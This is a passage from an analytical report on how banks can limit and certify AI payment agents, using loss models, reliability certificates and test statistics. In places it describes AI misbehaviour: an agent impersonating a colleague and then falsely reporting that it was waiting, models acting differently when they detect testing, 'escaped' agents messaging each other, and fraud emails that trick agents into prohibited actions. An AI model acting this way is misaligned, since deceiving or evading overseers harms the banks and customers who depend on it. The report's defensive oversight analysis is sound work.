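Loring (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, similarly argues that auditing individual actions will not reveal when an agent gradually begins to pursue its objectives by unintended means, so firms have to track behaviour over time. The bank still has to decide which totals to track, and it will miss some. Random checks of payments that went through automatically are a useful supplement, because they do not depend on anyone having anticipated the problem.

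### Delay, outages and ways around the check

The rules take almost no time to apply. The Microsoft toolkit's documentation gives a median of 0.012 milliseconds for a single rule, which is negligible for an agent that makes a payment every 30 seconds. A second AI model that judges the evidence might take seconds, which is acceptable for invoices but too slow for fast trading. Trading firms would have to rely on simple numerical limits when placing an order, as they already do under the American and European regulations, and do the slower analysis afterwards or on a sample.

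A delay between approval and payment can cause errors. If the treasurer approves a payment at nine o'clock and the bank sends it at noon, someone may have changed the supplier's account or paid the invoice by hand in between. The bank can reduce this risk by letting approvals expire after a few minutes and repeating the quick checks just before it sends the money.

The toolkit and BIAN's protocol both "fail closed", meaning that no action goes through if the check breaks down. This is clearly the right default for supplier payments, because a late payment usually costs much less than a wrong one. But failing closed also makes the checkpoint a single point of failure, so an hour's outage could stop every agent in the bank. A bank might make an exception for protective actions that are easy to undo, such as freezing a suspicious payment.

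The check also has to cover every route to the money. BIAN describes its protocol as impossible to bypass, but that can be true only of systems the bank has connected to it. Treblle found that 17% of the connection points it tracked were "zombies", which still accepted requests but had no legitimate traffic. Treblle's customers may not be typical of banks, and most forgotten connections do not lead to a payment system. Still, a bank should find and close old connections before it relies on the check.

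### Too many escalations

SAFR reduces the need for human review but does not remove it. Its white paper, in a passage quoted by the software vendor Akka, argues that the volume and speed of agents' decisions make traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible". Escalation is supposed to reserve people's attention for the cases that need it, which works only if there are few false alarms.

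Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, and the checkpoint escalates 90% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones. Of the manufacturer's 2,000 monthly payments, only about two would be wrong, but the checkpoint would escalate about 100 correct ones. Roughly one escalation in 57 would be a real mistake, so the treasurer would likely start approving them out of habit.

Loring calls this automation bias and dismisses memos telling staff to "review carefully" as theatre. Loring instead recommends random sampling, attempts to deceive the system, and fixed rules for when to stop it. More accurate tests would help most. If the checkpoint flagged 0.5% of correct payments instead of 5%, the treasurer would see about twelve cases a month, and nearly one in six would be a real mistake. The bank could also send the treasurer only the larger doubtful payments and hold the small ones for a weekly check.

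A bank should also decide beforehand what happens when the queue is full. It would be better to lower the agent's ceilings until people catch up than to loosen the test so that fewer payments reach the treasurer, because a sudden rise in escalations may be the first sign of an attack. A payment that nobody reviews before its deadline should not go through.

Even large technology companies struggle to watch their agents closely. Tech Policy Press' *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. It also quotes Google, which expects that containing and overseeing its internal agents will take "increasingly costly measures". These are good reasons to block harmful actions automatically wherever a clear rule is possible, and to give an agent no more authority than the bank can afford to supervise.

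### MAS's guidelines on AI risk

MAS's formal expectations are in a separate document, the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. MAS consulted on a draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and MAS told Singapore's parliament in August that this includes agents. By contrast, US regulators left agents out of their guidance on models.

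The guidelines do not apply yet. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on staff, skills and controls over an AI system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. These later expectations are the most relevant to a runtime check, so a bank could deploy a payment agent almost two years before MAS expects the corresponding controls.

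Under the guidelines, boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks with clear lines of accountability, and institutions should identify and manage those risks from development to retirement, in proportion to how serious they are, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution also remains accountable for AI that others develop or run for it. A bank that buys its supplier agent from a vendor is therefore still accountable if the agent makes a wrong payment.

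Broad principles leave room for better designs, and SAFR shows one way to apply them. But a bank could limit only the size of each payment, describe that limit as proportionate, and remain exposed to the S$10 million loss. MAS may address this later. It plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*), and in November it proposed a "know your agent" protocol for establishing who an agent acts for (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). The consultation would be a good opportunity to ask that any bank whose agents pay outsiders without approval set a ceiling on the total and publish the results of attempts to get past it.

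## A mathematical model of when loss limits are enough

Any limit on an agent's losses depends on what the bank can do after something goes wrong. The bank might let the agent make mistakes and rely on finding and reversing them, or it might make the most damaging actions impossible. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when finding and reversing mistakes is enough. The model is the basis for their rule, mentioned earlier, that detection comes too late for an irreversible loss larger than the bank can bear. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own.

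### How errors add up over many steps

The earlier figure of a 2% risk over 200 steps came from a formula that assumes errors are independent. Let *h* be the chance that a single step is harmful, and *T* the number of consequential steps an agent takes between human checkpoints. The chance that one step is harmless is 1 − *h*, so the chance that all *T* steps are harmless is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

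Suppose the manufacturer's supplier agent takes ten such steps per invoice, handles 100 invoices each working day, and makes a harmful error in one step out of 10,000:

| Steps between checkpoints | Invoices | Chance of at least one harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 (one day) | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (two weeks) | 63% |

Doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the chance. (Nagaraj and Lee mistakenly describe the growth as faster than proportional, but this does not affect their results.) The agent will make about two harmful errors a month however frequent the checkpoints are, but more frequent checkpoints reduce the time each error has to do damage.

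Real errors are not independent, because later steps build on earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent can reuse a small early mistake, such as a wrong ID, as if it were correct. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, long before the visible failure. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

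In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues had an AI model classify the 95 failures, so the percentages depend on that model's classifications. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents fail.

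One mistake may also make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models became less accurate after seeing their own earlier errors, and that larger models were also affected. The reasoning models it tested did not have this problem, so the effect may be small in current agents.

When errors depend on one another, the worst month can be far worse even if the average loss stays the same. At two wrong payments a month and $4,000 per invoice, the manufacturer would typically lose about $8,000 a month. If the errors instead came in batches of 100, because the agent occasionally saved the wrong bank details for a frequent supplier, the same average would mean one batch about every four years, costing $400,000. A month-long test would have only about a 2% chance of including a batch.

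### When detection and recovery are enough

Nagaraj and Lee start from a formula that banks use for loans. The expected loss on a loan is the chance of default, times the share of the money the bank would lose, times the amount owed. The version for agents is:

Expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ (psi) is recoverability. Recoverability is the chance that the bank detects the harm in time multiplied by the chance that it can then repair it. Reach is the blast radius, such as the number of accounts affected. *B* is the loss the bank is prepared to bear.

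Nagaraj and Lee apply *B* to the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, because an average over all sessions can obscure a rare, very large loss. A session is one bounded piece of work. In the example below, two $50,000 payments each affect one account. One goes to a regular supplier who will probably return money sent by mistake, and the other goes through a channel from which nothing can be recovered. The amount, probability and budget are from Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, and the two 96% figures are assumptions added here.

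| | Recoverable payment | Irreversible payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong payment per session | 0.594% | 0.594% |
| Recoverability (ψ) | 96% × 96% = 92% | 0% |
| Average loss per session | $23 | $297 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of sessions | $2,330 | $29,700 |
| Within the $2,500 budget? | Yes | No |

In the model, about 59 of every 10,000 sessions include a wrong payment, and all of these are among the worst 100. If the bank recovers nothing, those 100 sessions lose an average of $29,700 each. If it recovers 92% of the payments, only about five losses remain and the average falls to $2,330. Both cases look harmless when averaged over all 10,000 sessions. A bank that looked only at the most it would lose in 99 sessions out of 100 would also miss the problem, because wrong payments occur in fewer than one session in 100.

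The central result generalises the right-hand column. Let θ (theta) be the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic and *p* the chance of such a loss per session, under the worst attack the bank plans for. The argument then has three steps:

1. Detection and recovery act after the payment, so they cannot reduce an irreversible loss.
2. Even if the bank spent so much on them that every other loss disappeared, the irreversible losses would remain. In the worst 1% of sessions, these average at least θ × *p* ÷ 0.01, or θ itself if *p* is above 1%.
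3. If that amount is larger than *B*, no spending on detection and recovery can meet the budget, and the bank has to prevent some of the payments.

The bank can make this comparison before building the agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's full simulation, where many catastrophic transfers exceed $50,000, irreversible losses average about $148,000 in the worst 1% of sessions. The cheapest combination of controls that meets the budget makes 99% of the catastrophic transfers impossible, even though prevention is the most expensive control per unit.

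The proof's conclusion is largely built into its assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible payment. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review can block some payments in advance. Blocking 95% of the $50,000 payments would reduce the $29,700 to about $1,500, which is within the budget. For the $148,000 figure, the bank would have to block more than 98%. In this model, a runtime check that holds a payment until someone approves it therefore counts as prevention, but an alert sent after the payment does not. Partial blocking may still leave many losses at a large bank. In an earlier simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, review left a 0.066% chance of a catastrophic transfer per session, or about 660 such transfers a year at a million sessions a year.

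An action ceiling of $2,500 on irreversible payments in a session would also be prevention, because it blocks the payment beforehand. Such a ceiling clearly can solve the problem, although Nagaraj and Lee group limits on reach with recovery, among the controls that cannot. A bank that trusted the 0.594% estimate could raise the ceiling to about $4,200, but that is a small gain for relying on a number that might be badly wrong.

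Recovery also tends to fail when the bank most needs it. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, attacks occur in 3% of sessions. During an attack, the chance that a step causes a financial loss rises from 0.4% to 18%, reach grows two and a half times, and recoverability falls from 85% to 25%. A bank's recovery rate for honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how much it would recover after an attack. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 a session, less than half the true figure of $1,775. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

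Restarting the agent is often not enough either. Wang and colleagues judged that returning an agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### When many agents fail together

Running many agents averages out their independent mistakes but not a fault in a model they all share. Suppose each agent loses an average of $150 a day through its own mistakes. With thousands of independent agents, the loss would be close to $150 per agent even on a bad day. Now suppose that on 3% of days, a fault in the shared model costs each agent another $1,000. The average daily loss rises only to $180 per agent, but the worst 5% of days now include every day with the fault, and the average loss across that 5% is $750 per agent. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more agents does not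 reduce the average loss per agent on the worst days. The same reasoning applies to many banks that use one model.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. At that level, ten agents are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Buying models from several vendors may help less than a bank would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

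Some of that agreement may have arisen only because the questions were hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. Forecasting errors also differ from payment errors. These studies give a bank good reason not to assume independence, but they do not provide a correlation to use in the model.

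Faults can also spread from one agent to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If the average is higher, the outbreak can reach a large part of the fleet. It can reach 31% of the agents at an average of 1.2 and 64% at 1.6. Splitting the fleet into four isolated groups cuts the largest outbreak from a single starting point to a quarter of its size, but it doesn't limit an attacker who can get into all four groups.

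Isolation also has to cover messages between agents. Suppose each compromised agent can reach an average of 0.8 others through stolen logins and shared tools. If it can also persuade another 0.4 by message, the total is 1.2, and a security team that counted only logins and tools might wrongly consider the bank safe. The "GO" message between OpenAI's escaped agents suggests that such persuasion is realistic.

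Agents may fail together even if they share no model and nobody attacks them, because they react to the same events. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank that had 15 AI depositors and would survive if enough of them kept their money in it. Withdrawing protected an agent if the others were about to withdraw, but it forced the bank to sell assets at a discount, which gave the others more reason to withdraw. The bank failed in 77% of runs. In a similar experiment with lenders who could renew a loan or demand repayment, the borrower defaulted in 83% of runs.

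Fu and colleagues chose settings near the tipping point, used one model for every role in a simulation, and had no human depositors for comparison, so the percentages are not forecasts and do not show that AI depositors are more likely than people to run on a bank. But even under more favourable settings, the bank survived only 3 of 20 simulations. Letting depositors form groups whose members committed to stay cut the failure rate from 77% to 26%. A loss limit on each agent would not have helped, because a withdrawal returns the depositor's own money and so does not count as a loss.

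Models also differ in how they react. Of the seven models Fu and colleagues tested, four lost the bank in every run. Another never lost it but defaulted every time in the loan experiment. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that behaviour also varied widely among models trading in simulated asset markets. A mixture of models might therefore make a market steadier than a single model would.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a mixture is not always enough. Suppose each agent's own mistakes still cost $150 a day, but it also copies its peers, so it takes on part of their average loss. If it takes on 10% of that loss, the average settles at $167 a day. If it takes on 60% in a crisis, the average rises to $375 for every agent at once. Their proof assumes that agents copy each other more under stress, which they say no experiment has tested. The nearest evidence they cite is mildly reassuring. In a 2025 experiment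 by Hansen and Lee, AI agents followed the crowd less than human finance professionals had, although instructions to maximise profit made them follow it more.

Nagaraj and Lee want limits on dependence on any single model to be in place before problems occur. They also show that banks may not do enough on their own, because each bank pays the full cost of prevention while part of the benefit goes to other banks that its agents would otherwise have infected. This is a good argument for regulation, but a weaker one for simply requiring more vendors, because different vendors' models may make closely matching errors.

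### Lending agents that pass every check

A group of agents can also do harm that never appears as a loss to the bank. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that systems built from shared components tend to exclude the same people. If one lender turns down an applicant, the others may turn them down too.

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, show how this could happen inside a single bank even when every component passes its checks. The three work at Santander's AI laboratory but do not speak for the bank. They simulated 200 credit-scoring components and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had short credit records ("thin files"), so the components' estimates for them were less certain. Each component subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from an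 applicant's score.

For example, suppose two applicants both have an estimated score of 0.50. The uncertainty is 0.30 for the one with a long record and 0.65 for the one with a thin file. If the component multiplies uncertainty by 0.3 and subtracts the result, their final scores are about 0.41 and 0.31. With a pass mark of 0.35, only the first gets the loan. The component still passes its check, which tests whether applicants with the same final score get the same decision.

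In the simulation, a shared signal about losses made all the components more cautious over time. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, but no check failed. The researchers had set a limit of 5 percentage points, which is not a legal threshold.

They then added graduated containment, which starts with closer monitoring and moves on to reducing an agent's authority, isolating it and finally shutting it down. The system monitored the overall gap and, when it passed the limit, reduced the authority of the top tenth of the components and applied a correction that grew with the excess. This held the gap at 0.052. The system measured the gap perfectly and responded without delay, and the researchers did not estimate what containment would cost the business. The components were also simple formulas rather than language models.

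A system can pass every local check and still produce an unacceptable overall result. A single counterexample proves this, but the claim is modest, and the researchers do not say how often such failures occur. The word "collectively" also makes the problem sound more mysterious than it is, because each component was already penalising applicants with thin credit files. Comparing a component's approval rates for the two groups could have revealed much of the gap without looking at the whole population. Monitoring the overall result is still worthwhile, because gaps too small to notice in each component can add up when an applicant has to pass several.

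A cap on financial losses would miss all of this. Nagaraj and Lee set separate limits on financial loss, data exposure and rule breaches because there is no fair way to convert one into another. A bank using their model for lending would also need a limit on the approval gap.

### Which inputs a bank could estimate

Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration. They describe estimating real ones as the main unsolved problem, and the difficulty varies a great deal from one input to another:

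| Input | What a bank could do today |
|---|---|
| Steps between checkpoints | Count them from the agent's records |
| Loss it can bear | Decide it |
| Reach | Read it from permissions and test it, though forgotten access may add to it |
| Chance of an ordinary error | Estimate it from trials, and again after each model update |
| Recoverability of honest mistakes | Estimate it from past payment recalls |
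| Chance and recoverability of a successful attack | Mostly guess, since attackers adapt to the controls |
| Chance of a fault in a shared model | Guess, since it may never have seen one |

Errors in these inputs affect some conclusions much more than others. In the model, the irreversible $50,000 payment needs prevention as long as the true chance of a wrong payment is above 0.05%, about a twelfth of the estimate. An irreversible $10 million payment needs prevention if a wrong payment occurs in more than one session in 400,000, a rate so low that a bank could hardly rule it out by testing.

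The finding that detection and recovery are enough for the other payment is fragile. If the bank were 95% rather than 96% successful at both detection and repair, the loss in the worst 1% of sessions would rise to about $2,900, which is over budget. If an attack cut recoverability to 25%, that loss would be about $22,000. A bank can therefore use the model with some confidence to identify payments that need a hard block, but should be much more careful about using it to justify omitting a block.

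The chance of a shared fault is the hardest estimate for a bank to improve, because its own records may contain no examples. Supervisors could start by asking each bank which model its payment agents use and how much money those agents can move in a day. Adding up the amounts for banks that use the same model would show how much money a single faulty update could put at risk, without requiring an estimate of how likely that update is.

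## A proposed certificate of reliability for each agent

A bank could estimate some of those inputs by testing its own agents, but a supervisor could compare the results only if banks described and tested their agents in the same way. In September 2026, Hsu and colleagues proposed a common form, the Agent Reliability Profile, in a working draft circulated for comment. The profile is a certificate that one agent, as one bank has set it up, works reliably within a stated operating boundary of tier, setting, actions and controls.

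### The four parts of the claim

A Profile applies to a deployment rather than a product. The deployment includes the model version, the software around it, its tools and logins, the systems it runs on and a named owner. A vendor's payment agent with a read-only login and the same agent with a live payment login would need separate Profiles, because they can do very different damage.

The tier comes from the T0 to T4 scale. The setting is called the "operational design domain", a concept borrowed from self-driving cars, which may be safe on some roads and in some weather but not in others. For an agent, it covers the task, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance, from mortgage applications to margin calls, and expect the list to grow. The agent should also detect when it has left its domain. A tester could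 email the manufacturer's supplier agent a request to run the payroll and see whether it stops.

The third part of the claim sorts actions into twelve classes, roughly from the least to the most consequential:

| Class | Example | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Reconcile two sets of figures | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully |
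| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to settle a case | Fully |
| A5 Write to internal records | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Email a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire payment | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
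| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | It extends what the agent can do |

The bank lists the classes the agent may and may not use. A group of agents needs its own Profile because together they can move money even if none of them could do so alone, as when one looks up an account, another prepares a payment and a third submits it. The bank records the sensitivity of data separately from the classes, because an agent that reads customer files changes nothing but can still leak them. The classes also don't measure how much the agent could lose, since a $5 payment and a $5 million payment are both A9.

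Ceilings on payments belong to the fourth part, the controls. Hsu and colleagues list 55 of them in six layers:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | Writes out a plan before acting; flags irreversible steps |
| Tools | Narrow logins; caps on the value, number and speed of transactions |
| Harness (the software that runs the model) | Human approval; logs the agent cannot alter; a tested kill switch |
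| Environment | Separation from live systems; rollback of changes |
| Between agents | Checks on messages; limits on delegation |
| Control plane (the shared platform, if there is one) | A register of agents and tools; staged release of changes |

Testing can prove much more about a cap built into the payment tool than about how consistently a model flags irreversible steps, so two agents with the same number of controls may have very different levels of protection.

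A Profile shows which controls the bank chose and whether they work, but not whether they are strict enough. The supplier agent could have a faultless Profile even if its daily ceiling were $50 million. Hsu and colleagues leave that judgement to the bank and its regulator. This is reasonable for a common format, but a good Profile is therefore not by itself a reason to deploy the agent.

### Floors, expiry and platforms

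Some results are floors, meaning pass-or-fail conditions that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. In the draft's examples, an agent that investigates financial-crime alerts fails if it invents even one fact in a report, and a coding agent fails if it attempts a catastrophic action, even when a control blocks the attempt. The coding rule is strict but sensible, since an agent that attempts such an action may one day do so where no control blocks it. The other results are not combined into an overall score, so a bank cannot use fast, accurate invoice matching to make up for poor behaviour under attack.

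Both examples are valid for one month, or until something important changes. The bank attaches a list of which changes void the Profile, which require some retesting, and which have no effect. A new kind of task, a more consequential class of action, or the loss of an important control would normally void it. So would a new model version that might behave differently.

Testing each agent separately would be impractical at a bank like BNY, where 20,000 employees build agents on one platform. Hsu and colleagues would give the platform its own Profile, with a claim that no agent on it can, for example, act above T2 or reach another department's data. Each agent then inherits those limits. One counterexample voids the platform's Profile and the Profile of every agent that relies on it.

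The logic is sound, but a bank that found such a fault might have to suspend thousands of agents at once, so whoever decides how serious the fault is will be under pressure to call it minor. It would be safer for someone outside the platform team to make that decision.

### Who vouches for the evidence

The Profile has the same contents at all three levels of assurance, but the evidence behind it gets stronger at each level. At Level 1 (Asserted), software reads the bank's policies and settings and drafts the claim, and the named owner checks and signs it. Nobody runs the agent at this level. This should be cheap enough to do for every agent in the bank, and it can already reveal contradictions between policy and settings. At Level 2 (Validated), the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3 (Verified), a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests in that environment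 and signs the result.

The level can differ between the four parts of the claim, and the lowest one becomes the headline:

Headline level = min(tier, domain, actions, controls)

If an outside firm has verified the supplier agent's permissions and controls and the bank has tested its domain, but the evidence for its tier is a policy document, the headline is Level 1. If the weakest part didn't set the headline, a bank could pay for independent testing of whichever part was easiest and then advertise the agent as "verified". The tier is likely to be the weakest part for any agent that needs human approval, because even an outside assessor has to rely on the bank's own approval records to see whether people really review the agent's work.

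A separate flag shows whether an assessor has also benchmarked the agent by running it through hidden, regularly changing scenarios in an environment that all banks share, so that results are comparable between banks. The flag does not raise the level, because a good result in a standard environment is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a particular bank's logins, data and old systems. Small banks that cannot afford much testing of their own might still find it the most useful part of the scheme. The benchmark does not exist yet. The closest thing is a prototype from MLCommons (2025), the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, on which a product moves up by meeting reliability thresholds such as staying within its set boundaries.

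### An illustrative Profile for the supplier agent

Both worked claims in the draft are at T2, and neither agent can move money. The coding agent can propose a change to a program but not merge it, and the financial-crime agent can recommend closing a case but not close it. A claim for the supplier agent at T4 is harder to support. The version below is an illustration that Hsu and colleagues have not proposed or reviewed.

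| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tier | T4: it pays without approval, and the treasurer sees a report afterwards |
| Domain | One manufacturer's domestic invoices, for goods ordered and delivered |
| Permitted actions | Read and match records (A1, A2); update the ledger (A5); email approved suppliers (A7); pay approved suppliers (A9) |
| Prohibited actions | Add a supplier or change bank details; pay in advance; upload batches of payments; file with regulators (A10); change permissions (A11); create agents (A12) |
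| Controls | $50,000 per payment; $400,000 in any 24 hours for the whole account; separate checks of the supplier list and delivery record; kill switch |
| Floors | No payment to an unlisted account; no total above a ceiling; no invoice paid twice; no attempt at a prohibited action |
| Out of scope | Foreign suppliers, other customers, refunds |
| Validity | One month, or until a listed change |

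The prohibited actions need two kinds of test. First, a tester uses the agent's login to try each action directly, without involving the model. If the tester can add a supplier, so can the agent, however well it usually behaves. Then the tester sends the agent emails designed to get it to take the same actions. If the agent tries one and is blocked, the containment has worked, but the agent has still failed to meet a floor, so the bank cannot issue the Profile.

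At T4, the safe state replaces the treasurer as the fallback, so it needs the most thorough testing. The software should cancel the queue, alert the treasurer and list the payments already on their way. The tester should cause failures at the worst moments. One test disconnects the warehouse system halfway through a run. Another interrupts the agent between a payment and its ledger entry, to count how many times it pays that invoice. A third withdraws the agent's login while two copies are running, to see whether both stop. The tester should also block the alert to the treasurer, because the safe state has to hold even if nobody receives it. A reasonable standard would be that no payment leaves more than five seconds after the trigger, and that the agent cannot restart itself.

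A new model version, a new tool or a higher ceiling would void the whole Profile, and so would a wrong payment that the controls should have stopped. If the number of suppliers doubled, or a large supplier changed its invoice format, the bank would repeat the invoice tests but not the login tests. If the treasurer added a supplier in the normal way, the Profile would remain valid and the bank would not need to repeat any tests.

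Voiding all the evidence whenever the vendor updates the model could become very expensive. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which describes a similar scheme for AI systems in general, suggests recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change voids only the evidence it affects. A new model would then void the tests of how the agent reads emails, but not the test showing that the bank's software rejects a $60,000 payment. Evidence about ordinary software therefore lasts longer, which is a good reason to put as much of the protection there as possible. Srivastava has not validated the method in practice either.

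### How many clean runs are enough

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, independently each time. The chance that it completes *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

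Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time to collect them at 2,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 15 months |
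| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 12½ years |

Even at one wrong payment in 100,000, a bank that ran the agent for 1,000 customers like this manufacturer would make about 20 wrong payments a month, though each customer would see a mistake only about every four years. The agent also has to complete all 300,000 runs without a failure, because a single one would raise the bound on its failure rate to about 1 in 63,000.

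Simulation makes the number of runs fairly easy to reach. If each invoice takes 30 seconds, a hundred copies of the agent can process 300,000 in 25 hours. But the runs may not be independent. If the bank produced those invoices by rewording 300 real ones, and the agent's mistakes depend mostly on the underlying invoice, the 300,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 would. The bound would then be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000.

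The invoices in real use may also differ from the test cases, especially when fraudsters send them. Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

The value of a clean test record also depends on whether the tester would have noticed a failure. Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked, how many patients it followed and for how long. If the bank's checks detect only half of wrong payments, 300,000 apparently clean runs support a claimed error rate no lower than 1 in 50,000.

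Repeated attempts can also make the result unreliable. An agent whose true failure rate equals the bound has a 5% chance of a clean batch. If the bank keeps making small changes that do not improve that rate and runs a new batch after each one, the agent has about an even chance of at least one clean batch in 14. The Profile should therefore list every batch, including the failed ones.

A low failure rate per attempt may not be low enough against someone who keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several stages. In one example, the task has four stages, and the agent has been tested ten times on each without success. If the agent must return to the beginning whenever it doesn't complete a stage, this record is enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at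 most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the record supports the same 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

The same mathematics can describe a fraudster who has to deceive the supplier agent four times to get a payment. Suppose the agent resisted all ten test attempts at each of the four stages. If the bank's containment measures make the fraudster start again after every failed attempt, these results support a much stronger claim about reliability than if the fraudster can carry on from the last success.

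But the result assumes that the chance of success at each stage is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests cannot check this. They also show how a hidden common cause can invalidate the calculation. Suppose a fraud has two stages, and each works 1% of the time. Both succeed once in 10,000 attempts if the stages are independent, but once in 100 if the same weakness in the agent determines whether each one works.

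For these reasons, 300,000 clean runs are decent evidence about ordinary mistakes on familiar invoices but poor evidence about rare disasters, such as the agent emptying the account. To show that this will never happen, a bank needs the ceiling, which a few hundred tests can check.

### When approval stops being review

A bank can avoid much of this burden of proof by keeping the agent at T2, but only if the treasurer really reviews each payment. Hsu and colleagues would check this in the approval log, and would treat the agent as T3 if the treasurer approves payments out of habit.

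The log can be hard to interpret when the agent rarely makes mistakes. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, a treasurer who catches every mistake will reject about two of the 2,000 payments in a month, and none in roughly one month out of seven. A treasurer who never checks the payments will also reject none, so it could take several months to tell the two apart by rejections alone.

Approval times can mislead as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The reviewers approved 30% of the code in the first half of their records and 37% in the second half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their last reviews than in their first. Yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code spent longer waiting in a queue. A bank that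 measured time this way might conclude that its reviewers were becoming more careful, so it should measure from when the reviewer opens the payment.

The rise in approvals looks more like habit than a considered increase in trust, though the evidence is far from proof. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that approvals rose because the agents improved.

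Planted errors give clearer evidence, because the bank knows which payments are wrong. Ten are usually enough to expose a reviewer who catches very few, but showing that a reviewer is good takes more. By the same calculation as before, the treasurer would have to catch 29 in a row to show that the true miss rate is below 10%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask the user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it for a coding task and replaced one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught only 6 that the check missed, so using both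 would have stopped 943.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing the automated check as a product feature. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences, and a treasurer responsible for real money may be more careful. The announcement does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, 13.6% is so low that the treasurer could do several times better and still miss most wrong payments.

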